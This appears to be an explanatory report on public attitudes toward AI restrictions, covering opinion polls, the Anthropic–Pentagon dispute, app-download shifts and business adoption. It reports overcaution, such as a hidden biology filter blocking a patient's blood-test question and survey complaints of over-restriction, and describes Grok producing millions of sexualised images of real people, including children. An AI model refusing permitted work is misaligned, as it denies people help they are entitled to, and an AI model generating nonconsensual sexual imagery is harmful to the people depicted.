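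In Anthropic's survey, child safety and privacy were the only two of eight areas where a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters thought Congress should not stop states from enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online. Many of these rules would restrict teenagers, but pollsters mostly question adults.

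People who want restrictions don't necessarily want AI companies to write them. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought that rules drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Abiri raises a similar objection, that a firm can moderate speech fairly and still have no good claim to the power to do so.

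Most of these polls are American. The broadest international evidence comes from The Future of Free Speech (2025), which surveyed 33 countries in October 2024. It found strong support for both governments and technology companies restricting generative AI. For social media, larger shares than for AI wanted no regulation or wanted to leave it to the companies. According to Latham, general support for free speech ranged from 54% to 88% across countries, but no country showed widespread support for letting AI produce content such as deepfakes of politicians or insults to the flag. In the US, most people would allow someone to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow it in AI-generated content.

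### Supporting a rule and accepting a block

Someone can support a filter on biology questions and still be angry when it blocks a question about her own blood test. No published survey seems to have asked the same people about both the filter and a refusal like this. A survey could easily do so by asking people whether they support the filter, showing them the blood-test refusal, and then asking whether the company was right to block the question.

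Anthropic's two large studies come nearest, although they surveyed different people. In one, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values, and Claude sorted the answers. About 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too permissive or agreeable, while 13.0% mentioned malicious use.

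Among Claude users, complaints about too much restriction were about as common as complaints about too little pushback. The 11.7% probably understates how many would object if asked directly, because users had to raise the subject themselves. The interviews also took place in December 2025, six months before Fable 5's filters, and excluded people who had already left Claude in frustration.

The Public Record also has separate results for the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, and who presumably run into the most refusals. They were much less supportive of slowing AI down than the public, but about as supportive of government involvement (74% against 71%). Heavy use therefore doesn't seem to make people hostile to regulation. But liability or privacy rules mostly bind companies, so users can support them without expecting AI to refuse their requests.

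OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to studying real refusals by showing people actual replies. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied OpenAI's published rules. (If OpenAI compared replies two at a time, random rankings would agree half the time.) The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

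OpenAI points out that participants did not have to weigh children's safety when judging, for example, a reply containing erotica. Poll respondents, by contrast, learn what a rule is for but don't see what it blocks, so opinion polls probably make restrictions look more popular than they are in use. That would help explain why a public that favours strict rules rarely votes for a chatbot's refusal over another model's answer.

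People also worry that AI rules could be misused. In a May 2025 poll by the American free speech group FIRE (2025), 41% thought protecting people from misinformation mattered more than protecting free speech in politics, while 47% thought free speech mattered more. But 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

### The Pentagon dispute

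In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman answered that the military had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate terms to it.

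On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March, the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the government, while 31% sided with Hegseth. Respondents were told that Anthropic's rules were there "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions", which may have helped Anthropic a little.

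A poll for a technology think tank, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), had asked 1,976 adults about the principle on 25 February. Agreement between the parties disappeared as the questions became more specific:

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% |
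| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% |

The gap grows from 8 points to 15 and then to 64. The last row comes from the Change Research poll, so part of the jump may reflect different samples and the two weeks between the polls. Even so, the jump suggests that general support for company limits poorly predicts what people will think of a particular limit once politicians have taken sides. At the time of ITIF's poll, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

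A neutral question produced no majority. EMI (2026), a market research firm, asked whether people supported AI firms working with the government on national security, and 31% did, 32% didn't and 37% were in between. Support ranged from 22% to 42% depending on which company had supplied the respondents. Most of the polls above also used online respondents, so a lead of a few points in any one of them means little.

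### Claude's surge

The best-known figures on consumer reaction come from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained 9%, so a general rise in chatbot use can't explain most of Claude's increase.

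The uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend, peaking in the week of 9–15 March at about three times the app's usual level, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). But they don't seem to have hurt ChatGPT much. Its daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving them 2% below the previous Monday's level, and much of that fall was probably the usual weekend dip. In May, ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users worldwide.

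ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude's could grow substantially without ChatGPT losing much of its own. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

Claude was also gaining users before the dispute peaked. Apptopia (2026), a rival tracking firm, found that Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that February mocking the arrival of ads in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). Claude's app ranked 124th in Apple's US rankings on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to first before the last week of February, although the last few places are the hardest to gain.

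Claude ended up with many more users than it had started with. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts its share at 10% in March. The share rose to 13.1% in April and 16.6% in July, then fell to 14.4% in August. Apptopia later reported that August downloads were 57% below their March high. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the firm added Meta AI to the apps it counts. They also don't show whether the people who joined in March were still using Claude in August, since newcomers could have replaced them.

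The two firms disagree about whether people switched. Huang writes that many who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to move to Claude. Apptopia says Claude "is not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT, because 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. But Claude's daily users increased about twelvefold over that period, so the number who didn't use ChatGPT still grew about tenfold. Most new users seem to have added Claude to ChatGPT, but a minority may have left ChatGPT in protest.

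Anthropic's two conditions restricted the government but not the people who downloaded Claude in March, who could ask it exactly what they could have asked in January. Their downloads are evidence that they approved of the company's stand or disliked the government, but not that they would tolerate having their own requests refused.

The Pentagon, the customer that Anthropic's limits did restrict, took its business to OpenAI. This displacement would add harm only if the military used OpenAI's models for something Anthropic had ruled out.

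### Grok and the cost of too little restriction

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that this followed a meeting at which X's owner, Elon Musk, complained about the restrictions on Grok's images.

Researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). *The New York Times* conservatively estimated 1.8 million over nine days (about 8,300 an hour), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million, including 23,000 images of children, over 11 days (about 11,400 an hour). *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports both totals but warns that the second may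 be too high because some pictures could have been sexual already. The three separate counts are roughly similar in scale.

Several countries banned or restricted Grok, and its maker, xAI, had to limit the feature that let users undress real people in images. A safeguard against this might have prevented the bans, and it would have affected only users who wanted to make such images. A national block also stops people who use Grok for ordinary tasks such as checking a recipe.

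The scandal didn't drive Americans away from Grok at first. Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January and was 15.3% in February, according to Apptopia. In a Pew survey that month, 8% of US adults said they used Grok, against 6% for Claude. The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026) describes a similar rise in Singapore.

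Grok's US share fell later, to 13.5% in March and 8.7% in June. Its worldwide downloads in April were nearly 60% below their January peak, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026).

The figures could reflect a loss of trust or, equally well, a reaction against the restriction. Republic World links much of the growth to the image feature, so some users may have left because xAI restricted it. Competition is a third possible explanation. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, finds that casual users were leaving and that more of those who remained were also using Claude and ChatGPT. There seem to be no surveys of trust in Grok from before and after the scandal that could settle which explanation is right.

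The harm is much clearer than the effect on use. It fell on the women and children in the pictures. Many of them had never used Grok, so download figures don't measure their opinion of xAI.

### Business customers

Businesses want safeguards for some reasons that consumers don't share. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger an obscene joke, the airline has to apologise, even if the passenger asked for the joke. But a safeguard also harms a business when it wrongly stops the business's software halfway through a job.

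Anthropic does better with businesses than with consumers, according to Apptopia. The consulting company TCS has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and other regulated clients. Cautious buyers may value the safeguards, or they may have wanted the best model for writing code. Nobody seems to have published a study that separates these explanations, for instance by asking buyers to choose between models that differ only in how strict their filters are.

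Strict filters at least don't seem to have driven away many paying developers. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's marketplace was about the same in July, after Fable 5's filters arrived, as in May.

A safeguard can also lose a company customers who don't object to it. The supply-chain label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so a contractor that dropped Claude may have been happy with the limits on surveillance.

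### Who benefits and who pays

A simple explanation for these results is that people like restrictions that protect them and bind somebody else.

| Restriction | Meant to protect | Borne mainly by | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use of Claude | Americans, people facing autonomous weapons | The US military | More voters for than against, and a surge in downloads |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Everyone | Biologists, students, patients | Many complaints, though some critics accepted it |
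| Age checks for pornography | Children | Adult viewers | 83% support in a poll, but most viewing at the restricted sites continued |
| Replika's ban on erotic roleplay | Children | Adult subscribers | Protest and signs of distress |

The table fits the explanation, but these restrictions also differ in subject, notice and many other ways. A March 2026 poll of 1,251 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) is a better test. It found that 53% opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, while 66% opposed this for analysing American citizens' personal data. Both limits restrict the state, but the second protects the voters themselves, and support for it was 13 points higher. But some voters may just have thought that the military has a better claim to the technology.

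People close to those burdened by a restriction should also like it less. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%, a lead of 9 points, compared with 16 points among all voters. The difference fits this expectation, but it is small, and military families may differ politically from other voters.

The explanation fails in two cases. Fable 5's hidden limit angered many people it would never have affected. And Democrats and Republicans have the same stake in whether the government watches them, but they took opposite sides over Anthropic. Many voters seem to have cared more about whose authority the company was defying. Its stand won it trust among Democrats but probably lost it some among Republicans. App downloads aren't broken down by party, so they would show only the net effect.
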